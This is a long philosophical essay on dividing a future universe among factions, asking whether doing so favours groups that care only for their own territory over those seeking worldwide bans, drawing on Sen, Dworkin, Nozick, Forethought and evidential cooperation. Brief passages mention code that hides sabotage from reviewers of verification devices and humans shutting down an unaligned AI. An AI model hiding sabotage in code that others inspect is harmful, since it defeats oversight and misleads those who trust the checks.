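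The difficulty of inspection depends on what the treaty bans. A farm with a million hens is easy to see and needs constant deliveries of feed. A computer process that suffers may look like any other computation, so inspectors would need access to every machine and a way to tell which processes suffer. If the treaty banned locust-like values, inspectors would have to detect a motive, which its owner could hide until it was too late for anyone to intervene.

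Inspectors also have to trust their instruments. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked entrants to sabotage a device for checking nuclear disarmament. The device was supposed to report only whether an object was a warhead. The winner's program looked harmless to reviewers, but it changed how much of the measurement the device compared. An object with very little nuclear material could then pass as a warhead, so a country could take credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept.

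Stopping a violator is harder still. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries build civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds are seeking weapons, but it can't force them to stop. Assadi discusses proposals for stronger commitments. Governments could place large sums in escrow when they sign a treaty, or rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement by themselves. The disarmament contest shows the danger of treaty bots, because each side would have to trust code that its rival had helped to write.

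To close a farm that a determined government was protecting, an agency would have to be stronger than that government and any allies who came to its aid. Even if its mandate were narrow, it would have the power to do much more. Assadi says that if global institutions could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. A treaty with a small budget is therefore much better suited to goals whose violators give in to modest pressure than to a strict ban on something people are willing to fight for.

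**A government that can tax**, which Forethought prefers, needs to monitor less. Forethought opposes futures in which individuals have total control of their own resources, and worlds with millions of independent states and no way to make any of them contribute. A small number of governments might be enough. Tax collectors have to find out who owns what, but if someone who owes 1% of the tax evades it, the fund loses only 1%. That suits the minimisers and anyone who wants to pay farm owners to close.

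Abolitionists with 30% of the vote couldn't pass a ban alone. But other voters may care a little about animals, and under a shared tax, each voter's dollar is matched by everyone else's. Forethought concludes that which goals people share may matter more than how strongly they hold them. This is encouraging for a group whose cause is widely but weakly popular, though a group whose cause most people don't care about gets nothing from the tax and may have to pay for goals it dislikes.

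**A majority that blocks a minority** only has to watch those it distrusts. For example, Rohin Shah has suggested that humans with 99% of all resources could shut down an unaligned AI. The humans would have to notice what the AI was doing and agree among themselves, but they wouldn't need a permanent government.

Even so, a majority with far more resources may not be able to overpower a minority. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's income but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. A coalition with 5% of the world's output might hold off one with 95% in the same way. The majority would then be in player A's position if it cared more than its opponent about what the fighting would destroy. The method also doesn't help the abolitionists until most of the world agrees with them.

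Some dangers could give everyone a reason to accept worldwide enforcement. Physicists take seriously the possibility of vacuum decay, in which a region of space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The reader who thinks defence has the advantage puts the chance that someone in our universe could trigger this at perhaps 40%. If someone could, even the gardeners' guaranteed value would fall from s to zero, because any group with enough skill could end every garden. The gardeners would then need a worldwide ban as much as the abolitionists do. But an authority strong enough to prevent vacuum decay everywhere could probably enforce other bans too, and every universalist group would want to choose them.

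### Rivals, errors and tyrants

Other groups could make the same calculation as the abolitionists in the table. Suppose n equally strong groups each want a different worldwide rule, and each has a 5% chance of getting it in a divided world. A bid for world authority gives each a 1/n chance, which is better than 5% if there are fewer than 20 groups. So they might all bid, and each would also have to arm against the others. The resulting war would also harm groups that only wanted gardens.

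The rules that different groups want for the whole world often don't conflict. One group may want no factory farms, another no mining of Saturn's rings, and a third no software that suffers. A single agreement could give all three what they want, which no war could do. But the combined loss of output grows with the number of groups. If a hundred groups each obtained a ban that cut the remaining output by 1%, the world would lose 63% of its output. And some rules do conflict, as when two faiths each demand that the whole world worship their god.

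A worldwide authority could also enforce a mistake. For example, it might ban digital minds because its founders are 80% sure that such minds would suffer. If the founders are wrong, the ban would prevent an enormous amount of happiness. In a divided world, somebody would probably create a few digital minds, and others could learn from the result.

Bostrom lists several ways a badly run state can recover, or at least avoid dragging others down. Competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, people leave, discoveries made abroad filter in, and happier countries give its reformers a model. None of these would help under a bad singleton. In his words, "All the eggs are in one basket." A good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different societies within it, but then it would have to let some of them do things that others want to forbid.

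A worldwide tyranny could make errors permanent, because it might be unusually stable, according to an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that Assadi quotes. Its rulers would have no better society to compare theirs with, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, since a ban on all change is easier to follow than a ban on only the changes that threaten the regime. For this reason, Assadi thinks coordination among many powers may be a more promising aim than a world government. Bostrom adds that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm when opponents are powerful, although in some situations trying to prevent one could also be harmful.

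For the abolitionists, these dangers reduce both the value of winning and the chance of it. A ban on factory farming would do them little good if someone who supported factory farming later took control of the police force that enforced it. In a divided world, that person would have controlled only part of it.

### Tomasik's case for compromise

Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is reducing suffering, argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that even people with strong views about the whole world should usually compromise. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems despite the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of task), and the winner will impose its values on everything. Each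 side has a 50% chance of winning, so if winning is worth 100 and losing 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

The welfarists and the ecologists can do better by agreeing. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't need. They could keep some of every species, and build lifelike robots or simulated animals that don't suffer when eaten. If the ecologists consider this 60% as good as winning, each side gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

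Tomasik says the terms of a bargain should reflect each side's chance of winning, since nobody will accept less than they could expect from a fight. Those chances depend on future strength as well as present resources, so he advises small movements not to settle early for too little if they expect to grow. He concedes that this makes the bargain depend on power and may offend people's sense of fairness.

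The ecologists and welfarists gain because each group can first secure what matters most to it. Tomasik recognises that not everyone's values work this way. Someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would prefer a 50% chance of getting all matter, with an expected value of half the maximum, to a guaranteed half of the matter, which is worth a quarter. He thinks such people are rare. Wanting a worldwide prohibition is an extreme case, because a prohibition covering 60% of the world is worth nothing to its supporters.

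In another of his examples, a company trains robots with a method that is very effective but makes them suffer. After a long fight, the two sides agree that the company may use the method only if it shows an ethics committee a clear need. Suffering falls a great deal, which is nearly all that people who wanted to minimise it could hope for, but anyone who wanted no robot to suffer anywhere would still have lost.

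Even for such a person, fighting may be a poor way to get what they want. The abolitionists might have 30% of the world, with the other 70% held by a linear group that farms animals only because it's cheap. If they fight, the linear group has a 70% chance of winning the 80% that survives, so it expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it accepts a ban that reduces its output by 1%, it keeps about 0.69. It would rather accept any ban that reduces its output by less than 20% than fight. The abolitionists would then get the whole prohibition instead of a 30% chance of it, and would keep their own share.

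If the other group values the farms for their own sake, there may be no such deal, but the two sides could still avoid the war. Assadi mentions the political scientist James Fearon's idea that rivals for something indivisible, such as a throne, could draw lots weighted by each side's chance of winning a war. A draw that gave the abolitionists a 30% chance of a worldwide ban would be as good for them as a bid, without the destruction of a war.

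Both deals depend on promises. A group that wins a concession may use its new strength to demand more, and a group that loses the draw may refuse to accept the result. The abolitionists would also have to show that they were prepared to fight, and any other group with a worldwide demand, however bad, could do the same. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to give way, but that they may trade one sacred thing for another. So two groups that each wanted a ban might find it easier to exchange bans than to sell them.

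Distance makes a single authority harder to run. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across. Representatives sent as signals from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take another 55 million years to get back, which allows about 10,000 rounds in a trillion years. Inspectors could also travel as signals, but the galaxies they inspected might destroy them, and it isn't clear how anyone else would find out.

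His remedy is to do most of the bargaining locally, with every faction present in every galaxy so that each can watch the others. Better still, people could agree before the first probes leave to divide the universe among the factions, or to send the same compromise everywhere, which would also stop anyone from claiming more than their fair share. The abolitionists should insist on the shared compromise, since it could carry a ban to every galaxy without an authority that spans them all. This would work only if whatever the probes carried kept the same goals for billions of years while it learned and changed. Tomasik finds that very hard to guarantee, and thinks galaxies out of contact might drift apart and eventually come into conflict.

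## Does dividing the universe favour those who care only about their own part?

Suppose the factions agree, before the first probes leave, to divide the universe and never interfere with one another afterwards. This favours the gardeners over the abolitionists, even though the terms are the same for every group and each can do what it likes with its own share. The gardeners never wanted to interfere, so they lose nothing by promising not to, while the abolitionists lose any chance of closing somebody else's farm by force or by law. With a quarter of all resources each, the gardeners can still count on 0.25 and the abolitionists on nothing.

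Critics can therefore argue that such an agreement covertly favours people who care only about their own part of the universe, because it treats everyone alike only if nobody cares what happens elsewhere.

An agreement could easily have the opposite bias. One example is a rule that any group may forbid any practice everywhere. It doesn't mention gardens or hens either, but it lets the abolitionists close every farm in the universe and lets anyone who hates gardens close every garden. The abolitionists' guaranteed value rises to 1 and the gardeners' falls to zero, so neutral wording is little evidence that an agreement favours neither side.

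A better test is to imagine that a group changes its values but keeps its land. If the gardeners became shrine-builders, they would get a quarter of all possible shrines, just as they got a quarter of the gardens. If they became abolitionists, who want a worldwide ban, their land would not guarantee them any of what they want. So dividing the universe is neutral between wanting gardens and wanting shrines, but it favours both over wanting a worldwide ban.

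### Prude and Lewd

The economist Amartya Sen found a related conflict between personal freedom and giving people what they want. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with the common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would like them white. Sen proved that this kind of freedom also conflicts with a much weaker requirement than majority rule. He looked for a way of ranking outcomes for a whole society that meets three conditions:

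- It works whatever preferences people happen to have.
- If everybody prefers one outcome to another, the society ranks it higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
- At least two people each have some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls, on which their own preference settles the ranking.

No method can meet all three conditions without sometimes going round in a circle.

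Sen's example has two people, usually called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors once tried to suppress. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
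2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

Whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher.

The circle appears because both men care more about the other's reading than about their own. Groups that divide a universe can be in the same position. Suppose the abolitionists gain 1 by mining their own moons and 3 if their preservationist neighbours keep no caged hens. The preservationists gain 1 by caging hens on their own land and 3 if the abolitionists leave their moons alone. Each group has the right to decide what happens on its own territory. Whatever the other group does, the abolitionists do better by mining and the preservationists by caging hens, so each group gets 1. If both had held back, each would have got 3.

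This can't happen to two groups that care only about their own land, because each picks the use it likes best. Parochial groups that are free to run their own territory can therefore get everything their land can give them, while universalists with the same freedom can end up with an outcome that all of them dislike.

One reply to Sen is that Prude and Lewd can make a deal. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses a criticism by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who describes the two men as agreeing that Prude alone will read the book. It is hard to see what is illiberal about that. The post suggests that Cohen slightly misdescribes the example, because Prude will read the book only if Lewd doesn't, but it also treats Sen's argument as a bad one.

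The philosopher Allan Gibbard had built a version of this reply into the theory of rights in "A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim" (1974). If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is what Prude likes least, so Prude would do better to give up his right. Gibbard showed that rights don't conflict with the Pareto principle if people can waive them in such cases. For groups with a galaxy each, waiving a right in exchange for something is moral trade, and someone has to check that the other side keeps its word, just as someone in Sen's example would have to check that Prude was really reading.

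Other critics reject Sen's idea of liberalism. Sen (1971) replied that they were disputing his definition, not his proof. A critique on Econlib holds that a true liberal shouldn't be nosey. If everyone minded their own business, the circle would disappear. But this saves the liberal settlement by leaving out people with universalist values, who were the ones complaining about it.

Leaving out nosey preferences may not be possible for someone who wants security as well as freedom. On Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. The philosopher Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this account runs into a version of Sen's paradox and can't easily escape it by restricting which preferences people have. This makes sense, because a group that wants its galaxy to be safe from crusaders needs its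 rights most when other people do have nosey preferences. According to Mapping Ignorance, a website on science and philosophy, Hun Chung has shown that the conflict also persists when people describe the same events differently, as a miner and a preservationist might when they look at an empty moon.

### Preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to ignore nosey preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separates *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. If a government includes external preferences when it adds up everyone's preferences to decide who gets what, it counts some people twice. BLTC Research's *Preference* traces this argument to each person's right to equal consideration and respect.

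Dworkin's example is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that out of 100 citizens, 45 want the theatre for themselves and 40 want to swim. The other 15 would use neither, but they favour the pool because they admire athletes. If the government counts only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If it also counts the admirers, the pool wins by 55 to 45, but only because people who won't use it favour the swimmers.

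The abolitionists' wish to close a farm on somebody else's land is an external preference, so by Dworkin's argument it shouldn't count when governments decide what the farm's owner may have. But the argument depends on external preferences counting some people twice. The swimmers had already voted for themselves, so the admirers gave them extra votes. The hens have no vote and no share of the universe, so if the abolitionists speak for them, the hens' interests count once instead of not at all. Ignoring every external preference would also mean ignoring the wish that the hungry be fed, unless the hungry are present and can speak for themselves.

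In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a world of many communities. In his "framework for utopia", anyone can found any kind of community, whether for monks, communists or libertines, but each must win and keep its members' voluntary support. He argued that nobody can design the best society in advance, so people have to try many and leave the ones they find unsatisfactory.

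Nozick then sorts utopians by how they would treat everyone else. *Imperialistic* utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern of community. *Missionary* utopians hope to persuade everyone but won't force anybody. *Existential* utopians want their own pattern to exist somewhere, so that people who like it can live that way. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can accept it, though they don't care for the variety, and imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. This doesn't trouble Nozick, who remarks that "you can't satisfy everybody". He claims that the framework is compatible with almost every vision and guarantees none of them, which is a more modest claim than neutrality.

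The gardeners are existential utopians. The abolitionists look like imperialists but don't fit the description well, because an imperialist forces people to join a community, whereas the abolitionists want to protect beings that never joined one and can't leave. Somebody who freed slaves in another community would be restoring the voluntary membership that Nozick's framework requires. Nozick also argued that nonconformists don't harm a person who is very unhappy that they exist somewhere in his country. That argument answers Prude's complaint, but it doesn't answer a complaint made on behalf of a hen.

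### Is a fair division of resources enough?

No settlement is neutral between all values, as defenders of the division can point out, since no rule can satisfy two faiths that each demand universal worship of their own god. But settlements can still differ in how partial they are. People could leave everything to each owner or let every group veto everything, but they could also divide the universe and ban a short list of practices everywhere. Anyone who defends a division with no such list has to show that it is better than a division with a short one.

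A more serious defence is that a fair settlement gives people fair shares of resources, and how well those shares satisfy them is their own responsibility. Dworkin also defended this idea in his 1981 writing on equality, where he argued that someone who develops a taste for expensive wine shouldn't get a larger income than someone who is happy with beer. On this view, the abolitionists have expensive tastes. A quarter of the world isn't enough to get them what they want, but nobody owes them more.

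More money would help the wine lover, but even owning 99% of all resources wouldn't solve the abolitionists' problem, which comes from the rights attached to the other 1%. Owning land doesn't have to include the right to cage hens on it, just as it doesn't include the right to keep slaves there. A rule that divides resources equally leaves open which rights come with each share.

Dworkin's thought experiment shows how much these rights can matter. He imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend, until no one would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own. Suppose an auctioneer sells galaxies this way, each with the right to do anything in it. To end factory farming, the abolitionists would have to buy every galaxy, or pay the new owners afterwards and risk that the last one holds out for more. Now suppose the auctioneer sells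 the right to cage hens separately. If cages make resources 1% more productive, the other groups, which hold three-quarters of all resources, would bid at most about 0.75% of the total for it. The abolitionists could outbid them with about 3% of what they own. They would have paid the owners roughly as much later, but this way nobody can hold out, because no owner ever had the right to cage hens.

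Everyone has the same number of clamshells in both auctions, so the auctioneer's choice of lots decides whether the abolitionists' task is easy or nearly impossible. Selling the right to cage hens separately isn't neutral either, since somebody has to decide which practices get their own lot, and a bidder who doesn't want to cage hens might bid up the price out of spite or for profit.

The last defence of the division is that universalists remain free to bargain, persuade and pay. Paying might cost them little where the practice they want to forbid is only slightly cheaper than the alternative. But the starting point still isn't neutral, because the gardeners don't have to pay anybody for their gardens.

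### Liberalism forever

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend a different kind of divided future, in which markets and democracy govern even a galaxy-wide civilisation. They choose between institutions by how much value they are likely to produce, without first deciding which values are correct. They think writers on the distant future have underrated the ability of liberal societies to adapt. Marx saw real problems in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis, but markets and the welfare state changed the outcome in ways nobody could have foreseen in detail.

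Several of their arguments bear on the abolitionists. One is that *externalities*, the costs that people impose on others who aren't part of a deal, almost never reach everyone everywhere. A driver's risk of causing a crash, for example, is a cost only to people on the same road. They think the effects most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries. Like Forethought, they expect AI to make deals easier, so people can settle more externalities by bargaining.

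Car crashes and pollution mostly harm people nearby, but a universalist minds a farm a billion light years away as much as one next door. Goldstein and Salib use the economist's notion of welfare, which depends on what people prefer, and by that measure the universalist's loss is as real as any other. The total loss can also grow with the population. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by mining Saturn's rings, and each person alive would pay one cent to keep them. With 10 billion people, keeping the rings is worth $100 million, so the company should mine them. With a trillion people, it is worth $10 billion, so the company shouldn't. Collecting that money would be hard, though, because each person would rather let the others pay.

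Goldstein and Salib expect democracy to help. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behaviour by how many supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them $10 million. If he needs 500,000, he has only $2,000 for each, and he will win more of them by spending the money on a public good worth $3,000 to every citizen. A ban on factory farming costs a leader little money, so he might offer it even to a minority if he needs their votes. The abolitionists could get a good deal this way, but only if some leader answers to both them and the farm owners. If every group governs itself behind its own border, the farm owners' leader doesn't need the abolitionists' votes and has no such reason to offer them a ban.

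Goldstein and Salib's imagined future is somewhere in between. Planets belong to a hierarchy of federations, and the wider a federation is, the less it requires of its members. The widest may set only ground rules for peaceful relations. That suits groups that mostly want to be left alone. A worldwide prohibition, however, would need a strict rule at the widest level, where this future requires the least.

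Goldstein and Salib also hope that open debate will improve people's values. Someone who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome moral truths may die there, while people who keep talking to others may change their minds. If open exchange favours truth, and not just ideas that spread easily, the better values should gain ground. But this argument depends on isolation being a disadvantage, and a group that owns a galaxy with everything it needs can ignore outsiders and live comfortably. Goldstein and Salib could answer that such a group would miss out on other people's inventions. They argue that even groups that want nothing but resources gain from exchange, because one can specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computing power. Both then save time, which matters because more of the universe moves out of reach every year.

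Their case against seizing power rests on expected value. In their example, a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of taking over and steering the world to half of the best possible value, which averages out to 10%. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to reach 45%. The gardeners would find this convincing. The abolitionists might not, because a society that reaches 45% of the best possible value could still have factory farms. If the small group would ban factory farms, the abolitionists would prefer the democratic future only if it had a better than 20% chance of ending them.

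### How many kinds of people should share power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) estimates that about 10,000 to a million people should hold power if the aim is a nearly best possible future. This assumes that they differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen people do today.

In its main model, an auction divides up space. Most powerholders are "easygoers", who want a pleasant Milky Way and don't care much about the rest. The distant galaxies are therefore cheap, and two rare groups share them. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill space with flourishing societies. "Rivals" want as much space as possible for something else, such as copies of themselves. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all with equal resources, the future achieves B/(R + B) of the best possible value.

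Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With few powerholders, there is probably nobody of either kind, and the distant galaxies go to waste. Adding people helps until someone of either kind is likely to be present, after which adding more doesn't change the average result. Forethought then adds "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could, for instance by setting off vacuum decay. The table gives the average results, and its last column includes one destroyer per 100,000 people.

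| Powerholders | Without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Practically zero |

Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do so much damage, since others would probably demand checks before letting anyone leave the solar system, so it gives the argument about destroyers less weight than its other arguments. It also warns that the results depend heavily on guesses, such as how common bodhisattvas are, which it estimates at anywhere from one person in four to one in a million.

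One of Forethought's examples of a rival is somebody who wants as much of space as possible to stay pristine. The same model applies to this preservationist with the names exchanged, so the value of the future is R/(R + B) and the results are the same. The auction is neutral between the two because both want as many galaxies as they can get.

The abolitionists can't do this. For them, a powerholder who would run factory farms whatever anyone offered is a destroyer, and such people may be far more common than people who want to end the universe. If one person in 100 is a destroyer in this sense, a single randomly chosen ruler would almost certainly leave the world free of farms, but 10,000 powerholders almost certainly wouldn't. So the reasoning that supports spreading power widely when the goal is to fill space with good things supports concentrating it when the goal is a strict prohibition.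 Real rulers aren't randomly chosen, though. Forethought points out that many ways of concentrating power select bad people and are illegitimate, and the model leaves out both points.

Diversity can also help the abolitionists by changing minds. Forethought expects a lone dictator to surround himself with people who agree with him, and thinks that tens or hundreds of powerholders would be enough to correct this. Adding more, up to about 10,000, makes it more likely that somebody will search every known moral view for insights that others have missed, or act as the "champion" of a rare one. A single abolitionist with good arguments might then achieve more than many with land.

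### Victims

The universalists can also deny that they are like Prude. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only "to prevent harm to others". Nobody needs protecting when Lewd reads a book he wants to read, whereas a caged hen hasn't agreed to its treatment. The abolitionists say that the principle that protects Lewd also protects the hen, and that the farm owner is the one interfering in somebody else's life.

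If hens can suffer, this reply seems right, because an injury on the other side of a border is still an injury, not a matter of taste. The reply also weakens the objection from resources, since a fair share of the universe can't include a right to harm those who live there.

But the harm principle doesn't settle who may enforce it, or how much harm they may do in the process. Mill considered this kind of case when some of his contemporaries wanted to force the Mormons in Utah to give up polygamy. He disliked the practice and thought it bad for women, but he opposed coercion as long as the women accepted the marriages, the Mormons left their neighbours alone and anyone dissatisfied was free to leave. He would have let outsiders send missionaries, but thought they shouldn't otherwise step in unless the sufferers asked for help.

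Hens can't ask for help or leave, so Mill's reasons for holding back don't apply to them, though his caution about force still might. If a war to close the farms would kill more animals and people than the farms do, someone who cares about victims should oppose it, but someone who cares only that the practice stops would not. The harm principle therefore doesn't support everything a strict prohibitionist might want to do.

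Anyone with a theory of harm can also invoke the principle. A believer may think that children raised outside his faith will lose their souls, which would be worse than any cage. He isn't being nosey by his own standards either. If a settlement lets each group decide for itself who counts as a victim, the farm owner decides that hens don't count. If everyone instead adopts one answer, the settlement is no longer neutral between moral views. Evidence can narrow the disagreement about hens, because scientists can study whether they feel pain, but nobody has found a way to study the fate of souls.

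### Dead moons and doubtful minds

No one suffers when a company mines a lifeless moon, so preservationists can't appeal to the harm principle unless they can identify a victim. Future people who would have liked to see the moon might count as victims, though other future people may prefer to live in houses built from it. Mining a moon with wild animals would harm them, but concern for them might favour intervention, since many wild animals suffer even when humans leave them alone.

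Preservationists aren't simply nosey, either. Someone who would be just as sorry to lose Saturn's rings to a comet as to miners has a preference about the rings rather than about what other people do, so it isn't external in Dworkin's sense. Someone who minded the miners but not the comet would be closer to Prude.

Dworkin later allowed for such values. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished objections based on somebody's interests from "detached" ones, based on the value of a thing in itself, such as a species or a great painting. He accepted that governments may protect some of these things by law, but denied that they may impose one view on questions as close to religion as abortion is. By that standard, a liberal settlement could put the rings off limits, because miners would lose little by going elsewhere, but it couldn't so easily do the same for every moon, because settlers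 would then have nowhere to go.

Preservationists might instead argue that the rings belong to everyone, since nobody made them. If mining them required every owner's consent, a single preservationist could stop it, but so could anyone who wanted a bribe. Goldstein and Salib object that common ownership weakens people's reasons to put resources to use, and that splitting ownership among too many people invites holdouts. They favour giving people clear property rights to medium-sized areas, even if those rights go to whoever arrives first. Preservationists would then have to buy the places they want to protect, even though they think nobody should own them.

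Beings whose moral status is in doubt pose another problem. Suppose groups' estimates of the chance that a useful kind of software can suffer range from 1% to 99%. If each group decides for its own territory, the least worried groups will run the software and can sell its work to everyone else. If any group can veto it, the most worried group decides for the whole universe. If everyone votes, the group with the middle estimate decides. Someone who wants to take the risk seriously without giving way to every fear has some reason to prefer the vote, which requires a government that covers all the groups.

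Even a vote requires deciding who can take part. Goldstein and Salib note that AIs would be cheap to copy and easy to shape, so whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. They suggest denying a vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, capping the share of votes that AIs can hold, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They think the right choice depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters, and leave that open.

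Before the universe can be divided, the parties have to settle whether an AI counts as one of them. If it does, it owns a share and can refuse to work in conditions it hates. Otherwise it is part of somebody's share, and the promise not to interfere with other shares protects its owner rather than the AI.

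## Can cooperation with agents beyond reach help?

A treaty that bound every settler in every galaxy humans could reach would still cover only part of the universe. Space is expanding, and the distance to remote galaxies grows too fast for light to cross it. A signal that leaves Earth today could eventually arrive at galaxies now up to about 16 billion light years away. The visible universe extends to about 46 billion light years, so roughly 95% of its volume is already out of reach of any ship, payment or inspector sent from here.

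A value about the whole world also covers what lies beyond that boundary. If the abolitionists mind a farm a billion light years away as much as one next door, they have no obvious reason to feel differently about one 30 billion light years away. If those distant farms count, even controlling everything within reach would not guarantee the abolitionists an end to factory farming, because someone beyond reach may still practise it. The gardeners lose nothing if the rest of the universe counts, and although the minimisers can't affect suffering beyond reach, whatever they prevent within reach still lowers the total.

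Nobody knows whether agents exist beyond our reach. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, reviews the physics and thinks the universe more likely than not contains vast numbers of agents, partly because the simplest standard cosmological model is infinite in space. He argues that people here can cooperate with some of these agents without exchanging signals. His argument depends on what it means to choose rationally.

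### One letter, twenty players

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D without talking to one another. Sending C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while sending D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about their own money, and they all know that they think about such puzzles in similar ways. Each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D.

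On *causal decision theory*, you should judge an action by what it causes. Your letter can't change what the others send, and whatever they send, you get $5 more by choosing D. On *evidential decision theory*, you should judge an action by what you would expect to happen given that you take it. Because the others think like you, your choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose sending C should raise by q your estimate of the chance that each of the others sends C. You then expect an extra 19 × $2 × q = $38q, at a cost of $5, so C is the better choice if q is above about 13%. If the other players are exact copies of you, q is 100%.

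When Hofstadter ran a version of this game with friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated. One of the six explained that he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

Critics of evidential decision theory reply with cases in which it seems to recommend a foolish choice. Suppose a gene makes people like chewing gum and also causes deadly throat abscesses, while gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum helps either way, but gum chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. An evidential reasoner seems bound to avoid gum because chewing it would be evidence that he has the gene.

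Oesterheld answers that the gene presumably works by giving people a craving. Someone who decides by studying the figures learns little about his genes from the decision, because his reasoning already explains it. He adds that philosophers have developed theories that recommend both cooperating with those who reason alike and chewing the gum.

### Strangers nobody can observe

One's own choice usually provides no useful evidence about another agent's choice once better evidence is available. In one set of experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, 97% of players defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63% defected. We would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the standard explanation is that they are being irrational.

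People on Earth can watch, question and punish one another, so Oesterheld doubts that this kind of reasoning matters much between them. It could matter more between civilisations that can never observe each other, because they will never learn anything that replaces the evidence their own choices give about each other. Writers now call the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL.

Suppose the minimisers have almost eliminated suffering in their own region. They can use their next resources to remove a last trace of it, which they value at 1, or to build a society full of art and science, which they value at 0 but agents elsewhere who care about such things value at 100. Far away, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering that she could relieve with few resources. Neither she nor the minimisers will ever find out whether the other exists.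 But if she reasons as they do, their decision to build is evidence that she will relieve the suffering.

Oesterheld gives a simple calculation. Suppose n agents all make the same choice. Each can create b units of value for itself or B units for each of k other agents chosen at random.

1. If they all help themselves, each gets b.
2. If they all help others, together they create n × k × B units.
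3. Those units go to n agents, so each can expect k × B.

Helping others is therefore better when kB is greater than b. The number of agents and any priority for one's own values both cancel out. If each agent can help only one other, it should do so whenever it can serve the other's values even slightly more efficiently than its own.

Cooperation doesn't require anyone to return a favour. For example, people in a long line who don't know their places might each have to choose between giving the next person $5 and keeping $2. Nobody can pay back the person who gave to them, but if they all think alike, they all expect to do better by giving. One of them, say Dennis, can't reason that everybody should give except people called Dennis, because the others would make the same exception for their own names.

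Oesterheld requires participants in ECL to care about the state of the world, including the places where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out roughly what each participant wants and have the means to provide it, and everyone must gain from the exchange. This excludes the gardeners, since nobody in an unreachable galaxy can plant anything on their land. A division of the universe is also open to people who care only about their own part.

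### When the exchange pays

To study when such cooperation is worthwhile, Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances. Each agent has beliefs about how common each type is. When there are a great many agents, any one of them can ignore what it produces for itself, because nearly everything it values comes from others. But an agent that compromises also has evidence that others of its own type are compromising, and it loses the value they would have created. With two types, compromise therefore pays if

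(chance that another agent is of the other type) × (gain from its compromise) > (chance that it is of one's own type) × (loss from its compromise).

Suppose each agent that compromises gives up 1 unit of its own value to create 3 units for the other type. If p is the chance that another agent is of the other type, compromise is worthwhile when 3p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1/4. Someone who believes that every other agent shares their values expects no gain from compromise, because there is nobody to trade with.

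Small doubts about the other type's existence can also reduce the gains a lot. Suppose the value a type gets from each place is the square root of the resources devoted to its values there. Two types make an equal deal, and each thinks it is the more common one, perhaps because it takes its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. The table shows how much each would give to the other's values under the best such deal.

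| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Resources each type gives to the other's values | Gain over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
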